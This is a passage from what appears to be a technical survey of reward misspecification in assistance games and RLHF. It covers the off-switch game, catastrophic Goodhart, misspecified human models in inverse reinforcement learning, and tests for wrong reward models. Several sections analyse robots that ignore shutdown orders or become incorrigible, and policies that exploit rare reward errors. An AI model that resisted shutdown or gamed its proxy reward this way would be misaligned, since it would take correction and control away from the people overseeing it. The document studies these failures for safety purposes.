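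With square roots, the sensitivity at (1, 9) is 0.5 for x and 0.17 for y, so H names x. If H checks after every 2 units, R moves to (3, 7) and then to (5, 5), where the sensitivities are equal and H stops it. If R can move 9 units between checks, it reaches (10, 0) before H can intervene, and H's utility falls from 4 to 3.16. With logarithms, the same 9-unit move causes a catastrophe before H can intervene.

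A referee objected that H would have to know V and C to work out the sensitivities, and that an H who knew V could just give it to R. This seems a little harsh, because people can often tell that they have too little of something without being able to write down their whole utility function. The referee also objected that people aren't aware of everything that matters to them. This is harder to answer, because an H who has never thought about y can't tell that it is running low.

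Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies would lead to H's best possible state. At each step, H names the most and least sensitive attributes, and R trades one for the other while keeping everything else unchanged. The result requires the assumptions of both remedies.

In this model, R by definition stops when H orders it to switch off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that R must not hinder H's ability to adjust the proxy, and refer to the off-switch game for this. But a CIRL robot with no term for y would ignore an order to stop at (5, 5), as Carey's faulty robot did, because it expects another 5 units of reward from carrying on. Leaving y out of the reward therefore makes the off switch necessary, but can also make R ignore it. In the budget example with logarithms, whether R obeys determines whether H loses a little y or nearly all of it.

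### Close everywhere or close on average

Russell's near miss is safe in one sense of "near", when R's reward for every option is within e of H's. R can overrate its favourite option by at most e and underrate the best option by at most e, so its favourite is worth at most 2e less to H than the best. For example, if rewards range over 100 points and e is 0.05, H loses at most 0.1 points.

Learning from data usually gives a reward that is close only on average over the situations in the data. Suppose one option in a million is terrible for H, and R overrates it by 100 but values all the others correctly. The average squared error is only 0.01. If the mistake makes this option look best, R will choose it every time, and H can lose up to 100.

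*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that this is a problem for every method of learning a reward. If the average squared error is ε, some true reward forces a regret of order √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. C measures how much more often R's policy picks certain options than the data did. In the example, C is a million and ε is 0.01, so √(Cε) is 100. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't imply that a typical learned reward has such an error. But it does show that a low average error doesn't guarantee a low loss unless R's policy also stays near the options in the data.

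*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which the proxy looks good by any ordinary check. A text generator produces three outputs:

| Output | How often | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between the proxy and the true quality is about 0.88, but an optimiser that takes the highest proxy reward will always produce the third output, which is the worst of the three.

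Weaker optimisation would have helped. If R draws several outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four. By 19 draws this gain is gone, and with 100 draws the average is 0.47. The proxy stays the same, but more draws make R more likely to find the rare case in which the proxy is wrong.

### How large the rare errors are

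In that example, the proxy overrates the third output only slightly. When the proxy has no upper limit, whether rare errors dominate depends on how quickly errors become less frequent as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers learn a reward from people's judgements and train a language model to maximise it. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, and they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same D that measured how far a hypothesis was from H's driving.

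Suppose the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from that model. If the true utility is not heavy-tailed, these policies give H no more true utility than the original model did.

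The trick is to do something with an enormous error very rarely. Suppose R raises its average proxy reward by about 10 by producing outputs that score t or more with probability 10/t. The divergence depends on how rare such outputs were to begin with:

| Score t | R's probability | Divergence if the original chance was 1/t³ | Divergence if it was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
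| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, R can shrink the penalty toward zero by aiming for rarer and more extreme errors, but with the lighter tail the penalty stays at about 10 whichever errors R aims for.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility V, the result reverses. Kwa and colleagues prove that H's utility then grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided V has no upper limit. This can fail if the error is light-tailed but depends on V. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every value of V, but only options of middling quality have any error. Hard selection on the proxy then picks from those options, and H's utility levels off.

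The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the theorem. It comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the theorem, optimisation leaves H no better or worse off than the original model would have. For H to suffer a very large loss, the extreme errors would also have to do harm, for instance by using up things H needs. Kwa and colleagues mention shared resources as one way this could happen.

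Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On tens of thousands of texts, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, at a divergence of 13.35. This is some evidence that the failure isn't inherent to learned rewards, but both models are small and the search covered very little of what a language model could write. Kwa and colleagues expect that later sources of reward may well be heavy-tailed, since many real-world quantities are. One example is a trading system rewarded with its profits. Capping its reward would remove the heavy tail, but also any incentive to avoid huge losses.

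### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Other penalties work better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces it with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes making very rare outputs common much more heavily. In the example with the heavy tail, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 at a score of 1,000 and 18.4 at a score of a million, so the penalty increases as R aims for rarer errors. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the proxy reward bounded for sub-Weibull tails, a broad class. This prevents R from exploiting the error without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that H benefits.

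*Correlated Proxies* (2024) goes further and proves that optimising a proxy can improve the true reward even when the true reward is unknown. The method uses the chi-squared divergence to penalise changes in how often R visits each combination of situation and action. In the example with three outputs, the divergence is about 1 for always producing the first output and 49 for always producing the third. The third output's advantage on the proxy is so small compared with this difference that even a very light penalty makes the first output the better choice. In experiments on several environments built to provoke this kind of failure, the method always gave a higher true reward than using no such penalty.

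This is the strongest argument that losses can stay small. Its main condition is that R starts from acceptable behavior under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. That condition is plausible for many systems, but much less plausible when people want R to do something nobody has done before, because R then has to depart from familiar behavior to be useful.

Designers can also stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the true reward often rises at first and then falls as training on a proxy continues, as it did from (1, 9). If designers know that the angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors, is below some limit, they can calculate when to stop so that no reward within that angle of the proxy gets worse. Stopping then can leave H with less reward than further training would, since most of the rewards within the angle would have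 kept improving. The method also needs a reliable limit on the angle, and designers who forgot y entirely have no basis for choosing one.

### Actions that nobody can undo

H can correct most mistakes if R makes them slowly and they are reversible. For example, if R has moved from (5, 5) to (9, 1), H could tell it to move back. But if y represents a species or a person's life, H can't restore it once it reaches zero, and one bad step is enough to cause that loss.

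Methods that learn by trial and error are poorly suited to avoiding catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that it isn't enough for the average chance of catastrophe per step to go to zero. If R takes 10,000 steps with a 1% chance of catastrophe at each, a catastrophe is almost certain. The paper's algorithm, which can ask for help, makes the *total* chance go to zero as the number of steps grows, even if a single action can be as bad as possible.

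*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns a learner that does well when no mistake can be catastrophic into one that avoids catastrophe. The robot takes an action only if the same action was taken earlier in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise, it asks for help. The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the robot asks less often over time.

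Such a robot asks because the situation is new to it, unlike a CIRL robot, which asks because its reward model makes Δ positive. If the slow-route robot had worked this way, it would have asked before taking the icy pass, even with no term for safety, because it had only ever seen ordinary roads. But the method relies on a helper who gives safe answers and a similarity measure that accounts for ice. If the measure compares only road speed, the pass will count as familiar.

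### How capable R has to be

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophe results from an agent's competence. A humanoid robot with random settings just falls over, but a superintelligent one that pursues a random goal rearranges the world to suit it. They study fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes, and give conditions under which nearly any such reward leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe.

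Their conditions describe a world in which almost all outcomes are worth close to nothing to people and the present is much better than that. They also assume that R knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises its reward. Avoiding catastrophe then requires the designers to convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. H's actions in a CIRL game can convey some of this information, but only a little at a time. A choice between two roads conveys at most one bit, so the twenty choices that made the slow-route robot confident conveyed at most 20 bits.

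The assumption about knowledge is the weakest here, since no robot knows all the effects of its actions. Marklund and colleagues say that most reported cases of systems exploiting their rewards have been benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective afterwards. But most of these cases involved systems that could do little harm and that people could switch off, so they are weak evidence about robots that could do serious harm and that people could not switch off.

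They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This matches the budget example, where the ideal robot would be just strong enough to get from (1, 9) to (5, 5). But its designers would have to know where to set the limit, and they would have no reason to prefer (5, 5) to (10, 0) if their formula contained only x.

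## How accurate the model of the human has to be

R learns about the reward by interpreting H's actions through a model of human behaviour, and nobody has a perfect one. It therefore matters a lot whether a slightly wrong model leads R to a slightly wrong reward or to a completely wrong one.

### Behaviour alone does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that R can't learn both the human model and the reward just by watching H, however long it watches. They split the source of H's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of H's biases and mistakes. R sees only the policy that the two produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that R already knows this policy perfectly, so more observation wouldn't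 help.

Any reward function then fits, given a suitable planner. Take an H who always makes staples and never paperclips:

| H's planner | H's reward |
|---|---|
| Picks what H likes best | H likes staples |
| Picks what H likes least | H likes paperclips |
| Makes staples regardless | H likes neither |

All three explanations predict the same choices. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning disappear if R watches an optimal H in enough different environments, but this one may remain because each explanation can also account for the new behaviour.

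If R can't rule out any reward function, it can't protect H from a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever R does, under some reward function its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose R has two options, each worth anything from −1 to 1. The maximum regret is 2, and R could incur all of it by picking either option outright. Choosing by coin toss limits R's expected regret to 1, which is the lowest limit it can guarantee.

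When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Any planner and reward that explain H's policy also produce it in one short extra step, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. "H does this and wants nothing" is close to that limit because it adds very little to the policy. A sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify which of H's actions are mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which H wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible.

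A robot that believed the reversed explanation would treat H's use of the off switch as a sign to carry on. In the off-switch game, this is the case where E[π′] is negative, and R never has an incentive to defer.

The simplicity result has a technical weakness because a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

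More importantly, the theorem describes an R that starts with no assumptions about H's planner, whereas the designers of a CIRL game give R a human model at the outset. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions of this kind are the way to avoid the problem, and call them normative because no observation can establish them. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning H's reward. But designers have to supply part of the human model, and they can't count on H's behaviour to reveal a mistake in that part.

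### Whether there is a true reward to learn

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that H has a reward function, which R may be unable to find. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that H has one, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A reward function, however, ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin is right, no such ranking captures human values completely, and the "true utility function" that a CIRL robot tries to estimate does not exist. R's uncertainty doesn't help, because it is only about *which* reward function H has, and every θ would be wrong, however many the designers included.

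One reply is that we can still rank many outcomes when values have no common measure. Suppose we rate three policies for moderating an online forum on free expression and on safety. The first scores 6 on both, the second scores 5 on both, and the third scores 9 on expression and 2 on safety. The first is better than the second however we weigh the two values. Only the comparison with the third is unclear. If R allows for incomplete preferences, as Benavoli and colleagues proposed, it can reject the second policy without asking H and ask only about the other two.

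Spizzirri calls methods of this kind a real improvement but argues that the system still has to choose somehow. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person about every decision, which doesn't scale. The objection to asking seems too strong, because R would need to ask only when H's values conflict, and we would want it to ask then anyway. Spizzirri also discusses moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If it is true, R does have something to estimate, but people would still need a way to check the estimate.

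The objection matters most for hard conflicts between values, and the failures described so far didn't involve such conflicts. The robot that took the icy pass was wrong about what H wanted, and we can see that without a common measure of liberty and mercy. In cases like this, R can be right or wrong about what H wants, so the accuracy of its human model still matters.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

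*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, formally defines when an error in the human model is tolerable. Suppose f(r) is the behaviour that R's model predicts for an H with reward r, and g(r) is what such an H actually does. If H's true reward is r\*, R observes g(r\*) and looks for a reward r′ that explains it, so that f(r′) = g(r\*). The model f is robust to g if every such r′ is close enough to r\*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker one requires r′ and r\* to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

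The definition also requires the model to lead to a good enough reward when it is correct, and to allow for any behaviour that H could really produce. It assumes unlimited data, so it covers only errors that more observation won't fix.

Skalse and Abate apply the stronger standard to the three most common human models:

| Human model | What it assumes | What it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | H always takes a best action | Nothing |
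| Noisily rational | H usually takes better actions, with noise β | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | H seeks reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The optimal model is fragile because R treats everything H does as a best action, so every mistake by H changes R's estimate of what is best. The model also fails the weaker standard.

A wrong β can be harmless because R makes up for it by rescaling the reward. Suppose β is really 2 and one option is worth 1 more to H than another, so H picks the better option about 62% of the time. If R assumes β is 1, it infers a difference of only 0.5. R halves every other difference too, so the options stay in the same order. In the off-switch game, Δ is also halved but keeps its sign. The scale can still matter if asking has a fixed penalty, because the halved Δ may no longer exceed it. R also needs to have the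 rescaled rewards among its hypotheses. The slow-route robot would not have had them, because it considered only two hypotheses.

Under the weaker standard, the noisily rational model tolerates much more. H's errors can follow any pattern, as long as H takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The model fails when H is biased enough to take a worse action most often.

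### Small errors about patience and about the world

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model, which is R's account of where each action leads. Skalse and Abate at first expected small errors of this kind to have small effects, since the definition required an exact match.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transition model, however small, none of the standard models of the human can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

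They explain the discount result with an example in which H can go straight to a destination or pass through another place first. One can move reward from the second leg of the detour to the first without changing what H does, but the amount to add to the first leg for each unit removed from the second depends on H's discount factor.

Suppose the direct route is worth 0, and the detour has a penalty of 90.5 on the first leg and a reward of 100 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.91, the detour is worth −90.5 + 91 = 0.5, so it is in H's interest. But H is slightly too impatient and acts on a factor of 0.90, which makes the detour seem worth −0.5, so H usually goes straight. R assumes that H uses 0.91, infers that the detour is worth −0.5, and goes straight as well. If both amounts are a hundred times larger, the detour is worth 50 and R infers that it is worth −50.

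An error of 0.01 can do this only because the detour involves two large amounts that nearly cancel out. That is probably rare over two steps, but small errors about patience compound over longer periods. A benefit 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 13% at 0.98. Suppose the benefit is worth 100 when it arrives and requires a sacrifice of 20 now. An H who acts on 0.98 will usually turn it down. If R assumes 0.99, it will conclude that H values the benefit at less than 55. Many decisions about health and savings also involve a sacrifice now for a benefit much later.

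Skalse and Abate illustrate the transition result with a slippery floor. When H steps right, H is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. R assumes the floor is dry and every step lands where H aims. Suppose H's reward is −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Stepping right is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so H steps right. R infers that H likes to land directly to the right. If the floor later dries, R will step right even though H would then prefer to step left.

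If R had known the floor was slippery, it would have noticed a second explanation, that H gets a reward of 1 for any landing to the right. Both explanations predict the same steps, so R would have stayed unsure and had a reason to ask H on the dry floor. With the wrong transition model, R is instead confident in the wrong explanation, which makes it more likely to be wrong and less likely to defer.

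A third theorem concerns small errors in predicting H's behaviour in general. Skalse and Abate prove that if a human model's predictions change continuously with the reward, a small error in those predictions can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For example, with β = 1, H chooses an option 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 to H, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth −0.01. If R's model is off by half a percentage point, R can get the sign of the option's value wrong. This error hardly matters when H barely cares about the option, but the theorem also holds if R considers only rewards of a fixed overall size, because a reward can contain large amounts that cancel out, as on the detour.

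All these theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail, even if almost no one has either of them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest looking at a set of likely rewards instead. They add that some failures may disappear if R considers fewer reward functions, provided the true one is still included.

### Conditions under which small errors stay small

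Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure R's error as the squared distance between its estimate of θ and the true value, and prove one positive and one negative result.

The bad result applies when H's actions are continuous, like the setting on a thermostat. For any human model and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues construct an H whose behaviour is as close as we like to the model, in every state and for every θ, and whose most likely actions are the observed ones. Yet R's squared error is more than half the largest that Θ allows. This H deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data. If R saw H choose 20.137 degrees, for example, this H strongly favours 20.137 but hardly ever chooses 20.136. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to behave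 like this.

The good result rules out such spikes. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, both in R's model and in H's real behaviour. The expected squared error is then at most

2D/c,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between H's behaviour and the model's prediction at the true θ, averaged over the states H visits. If designers halve D, the limit on the squared error halves too.

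Suppose θ, which ranges from −2 to 2, is how much more H values the slow road than the fast one, and R models H as noisily rational with β = 1. Under this model, an H with θ = 1 takes the slow road 73% of the time, but the actual H sometimes misses the turning and takes the slow road only 70% of the time. D is then 0.0024 and c is 0.105, so the squared error is at most 0.046 and the error is at most about 0.21. With plenty of data, R estimates θ at 0.85, an error of 0.15.

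The condition on c roughly requires that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again as θ keeps rising. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues gave a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, but found that many natural biases satisfy it. They tested reward learning in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, using simulated biases and data from real people. Small differences between the people and the model did not lead to large errors in the learned reward.

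Large differences between H and R's model of H can do more harm than small ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know what kind of irrationality H has with robots that treat every H as noisily rational. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted H goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for H to notice. R assumes that H saw both, so it concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the other.

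Skalse and Abate raise several objections to the optimistic result. A small distance in θ doesn't guarantee a similar ranking, since 0.01 and −0.01 are close but have opposite signs. The proof assumes that only one θ fits the data best, which is usually false. It is also unclear how often the condition on c holds. Hong and colleagues concede that they bound the error in θ and not H's loss, because in some environments a tiny disagreement about the reward greatly changes the outcome.

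The two sets of theorems are consistent. The detour and the slippery floor cause trouble because R's formula has a separate number for each leg or each kind of landing, so large errors in the reward can correspond to small differences in behaviour. A formula with fewer numbers would allow fewer errors of this kind, but it would also be more likely to leave out something H cares about, so Milli and colleagues recommended erring towards a richer formula. Designers who follow that advice need a more accurate model of H, especially of H's patience and of what H expects actions to do.

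### Options that H did not have

R also has to know which options H was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper catches the eye. The shopper didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If R assumes that the shopper compared the two, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

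Freedman, Shah and Dragan tested how much harm it does when a robot is wrong about which options a human could choose from. They simulated a human showing a robot paths through four small grid worlds that contained lava, and varied both the paths the human could choose from and the paths the robot thought were available. They measured regret against what the robot would have achieved with the right set of options. The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so the robot's mistake usually made no difference to what it did.

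One kind of error was much worse than the rest. It occurs when the best path exists only in R's model and H also has paths that the model lacks. Regret then averaged about 2.1 and reached 24.7, compared with an average of 0.2 or less for the two most similar kinds of error. For example, H may have only two bad paths and choose the one with slightly less lava. If every other path in R's model is shorter and has less lava, R concludes that H prefers long paths through lava, which is the opposite of what H prefers.

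Some of the errors cancel out. Suppose two sets of options lead H to make the same choice. If R does worse by mistaking the first set for the second, it does better by the same amount when it mistakes the second for the first. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

When H's actual options and the options R assumed both included the best path, R tended to be overconfident if it left out some of H's options and underconfident if it assumed too many. Freedman, Shah and Dragan suggest giving R a large set of options as a precaution. This should also make R more likely to defer to H, because an overconfident robot has less reason to ask. However, the experiments used mostly random sets, and real people overlook options more systematically.

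### A limit on what H can convey

In the examples so far, R learned the wrong reward because H made mistakes, or because R was wrong about H's situation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a failure that occurs only because R treats H as someone working alone. In this case, H is perfectly rational, the reward formula is correct, and R's prior includes the truth.

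H and R are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and they have already put one block on top of another. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. H places the third block and R places the fourth. A correct block scores 1 and a wrong block scores −1. Let b be R's prior probability that H wants the wide shape.

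R asks what H would do alone. An H who wanted the wide shape would have to place the next block at the side. An H who wanted the tall shape could start with either block, so R expects the side half the time. If H places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives R's new belief in the wide shape:

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is the most that R can come to believe in the wide shape after H's move, because a block on top would rule it out:

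| Prior b | Highest belief after H's move |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |

R places its own block at the side only if its belief is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. Suppose b is 1/4 and H wants the wide shape. If H places a block at the side, R puts the last one on top and completes the tall shape. If H places a block on top, R becomes certain that H wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. H gets the wrong shape either way. Assuming a more rational H doesn't help, since the formula already describes an H who never makes errors.

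More generally, suppose an H who works alone has k equally good moves for the true goal, all of which are also among the m equally good moves for the other goal. R's belief in the true goal can then rise to at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). If k and m are equal, R learns nothing from H's move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot "short-term incorrigible"; in a longer game, H might get another chance to correct it. If the prior is right and H acts as if alone, R's belief is correct, and building the tall shape is the best choice on average. But an H who wants the wide shape and knows that R will misunderstand has no way to prevent it.

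### Treating H's actions as signals

The remedy is for R to assume that H chooses actions partly to inform R. An H who wants the tall shape should place a block on top first, because R then knows what to do, whereas a block at the side might lead R to build the wide shape. If R expects H to think this way, a block at the side can only mean the wide shape. R becomes certain of H's goal after one move, whatever b was, and H gets the full score of 2 for either shape. Signalling doesn't lower H's score, because H can start the tall shape with either block.

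Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the method gives the best possible result in any game like this, where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They also provide an algorithm that checks whether a game qualifies. They leave for later work games in which one action suits several goals.

The signals rely on H's preference for one move over the other, which can be very slight. To work out what H will do, R imagines H dealing with a robot that sometimes makes errors and treats H as working alone. At b = 1/4 and a noise of β = 1 in the imagined robot, an H who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 from a block on top and 1.20 from one at the side. If the noise is only 0.05, the advantage of the block on top falls to 0.0007. A perfectly rational H would still act on that difference, but a real person would not notice it. People would therefore need to learn the convention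 some other way, or find it obvious.

An older objection to reading actions as signals, made by Milli and Dragan (2019) in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, is that R may not know whether H is trying to teach it. They prove that in any game where both players share the payoff, taking H's actions literally is more robust to a wrong assumption about whether H is teaching. Their experiments with human data agree with this result and show that R is sensitive to being wrong when it expects teaching.

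The blocks show how this can happen. At b = 1/4, these are the average scores:

| | H acts as if alone | H signals |
|---|---|---|
| R takes H literally | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| R expects signals | 1.25 | 2 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it scores 1.5 whether or not H signals. The robot that expects signals does better if H signals, but if H doesn't, it builds the wide shape for half of the people who want the tall one. At b = 1/4, it scores higher on average than the literal robot if more than a third of people signal. At b = 0.1, more than 78% must signal. So the stronger R's prior is, the surer R should be that H is signalling before it lets a single move overturn that prior.

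Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals responds more to H, whether or not its model of H is accurate, which gives H more control over the result. This is true of the blocks. An H who gets the wrong shape from such a robot can learn to start with the other block next time, whereas no move would have made the literal robot build the wide shape. Average scores don't capture this advantage. The advantage depends on H noticing the mistake and having another turn, so it matters more in a game that H can repeat than in one where the first wrong structure is permanent.

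## Whether the robot can detect that its reward model is wrong

If H gets the wrong shape from R, H can see that something went wrong. R might be able to detect it too, because a wrong reward model often predicts H's actions badly. If H keeps acting in ways that no reward R considers can explain, R has reason to suspect that its model is wrong.

A Bayesian robot doesn't detect by default that its reward model is wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares R's hypotheses with each other. When H takes the slow route on 55 of 100 trips, the slow-route robot becomes almost certain that H dislikes speed. But under that hypothesis, H should take about 73 slow trips, and 55 is four standard deviations below that. A robot that also checked how well each hypothesis fits the data would find that both fit poorly.

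The faulty robot in Carey's game could have made the same check. H's orders to take a′ and then to shut down gave it no information about θ, but with ε at 0.01, their combined probability was only 1 in 60,000 for every value of θ.

When the misfit is small, the check needs a lot of data. If H takes the slow road 70% of the time, as in the original example, an ordinary statistical test needs about 1,600 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 73%, but R became confident after about ten choices.

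### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues simulated how R's obedience changes when its formula has the wrong features. In each round, H orders one of 10 actions. Each action has 10 randomly drawn numbers as features, and H's reward is a weighted sum of them. H is noisily rational with β = 2. R sees either only some of the features H cares about, or all of them plus some irrelevant ones. R estimates H's weights by maximum likelihood, picking the weights that make H's orders so far most probable. It then takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

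R was less obedient when its reward model was missing features, because an order that depends on a feature R can't see tends to look like a mistake. Superfluous features made R more obedient by giving it more ways to explain each order. Robots with superfluous features still reached the highest possible reward in the end, since they could learn the true weights, which are zero for those features.

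### A test based on the first order

A maximum-likelihood robot almost always obeys H's first order. Suppose some set of weights makes the ordered action better than each of the other nine by 1. With β = 2, an H with those weights would give this order about 15% of the time. If the weights are ten times larger, the difference is 10 and the probability rises to 94%. R chooses the weights that make the order most probable, so it picks large weights under which the ordered action is best, and then takes that action. Designers have to limit the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights would always fit the order better and there would be no maximum-likelihood estimate. R refuses a first order only if no weights could make the ordered action best.

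If R has all the right features, it should rarely refuse a first order, so a robot that would refuse many first orders is probably missing a feature. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. R obeys every order for the first ten rounds, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it received. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is close to 1, R starts acting on its own estimate of the reward. Otherwise, it keeps obeying H.

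In the simulations, robots with missing features earned more reward with this test than without it, and robots with the right features did equally well either way. The test also makes a robot more corrigible exactly when there is evidence that its reward model is wrong.

The test detects large gaps in R's features much better than small ones. If R sees only one feature, only two of the ten actions can be best, the ones with the most and the least of that feature, so R would refuse most first orders. But with nine randomly drawn features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights. If R lacks only one of H's ten features, it would therefore obey every first order and pass the test.

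The test also doesn't work for a robot that acts on its posterior mean, because a strong prior can make the robot refuse the first order even when its features are right. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to use the cruder maximum-likelihood estimate. Another reason is that a wrong β only rescales that estimate, which doesn't change the robot's choice of action.

### Learning less from corrections that make no sense

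People can also correct a robot physically. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to change its path. Suppose H pushes the arm away from H's body and accidentally lowers it a little. R's formula has a term for distance from the table but none for distance from people, so an ordinary robot concludes that H wants the cup closer to the table.

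To avoid this, R can compare H's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features R knows. If H had only wanted to lower the arm, pushing straight down would have been easier. R estimates the noise in H's behaviour as

β = 2(|u|² − |u\*|²)/k,

where |u| is the strength of H's push, |u\*| is the strength of the smallest push with the same effect, and k is the number of dimensions in which H can push. (Bobu and colleagues use the inverse of this β, so theirs is high when the push makes sense.) In two dimensions, a push of 3 downwards and 4 sideways has a total strength of 5. A push of 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so β is 25 − 9 = 16. If H had pushed straight down, β would have been 0.

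R uses β to estimate how likely the push was to concern something in its formula. The researchers calibrated this step on pushes whose purpose they knew. R then learns fully from a push it can explain, learns less from a doubtful one, and ignores one it is sure it can't explain.

To test the estimate of β, 12 people pushed the arm to change its height above the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated β with different features left out of R's formula. Pushes that the formula could explain looked significantly less noisy than those it couldn't (p = 0.0017). The unexplained pushes still changed features that were in the formula, so an ordinary robot would have learned something false from them.

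In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected an arm that held the cup too high or at the wrong angle. They worked with both an ordinary robot and the cautious robot on tasks where R's formula included the feature they were correcting and tasks where it didn't. Regret was measured by how far the path's features were from the ones participants were trying to teach. The cautious robot had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two robots did equally well when it was present (p = 0.9991).

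Participants also noticed less unintended learning in the cautious robot (p = 0.0046). But they didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the robot avoided learning something false in place of the missing feature but still couldn't learn the feature itself.

### When a known feature hides a missing one

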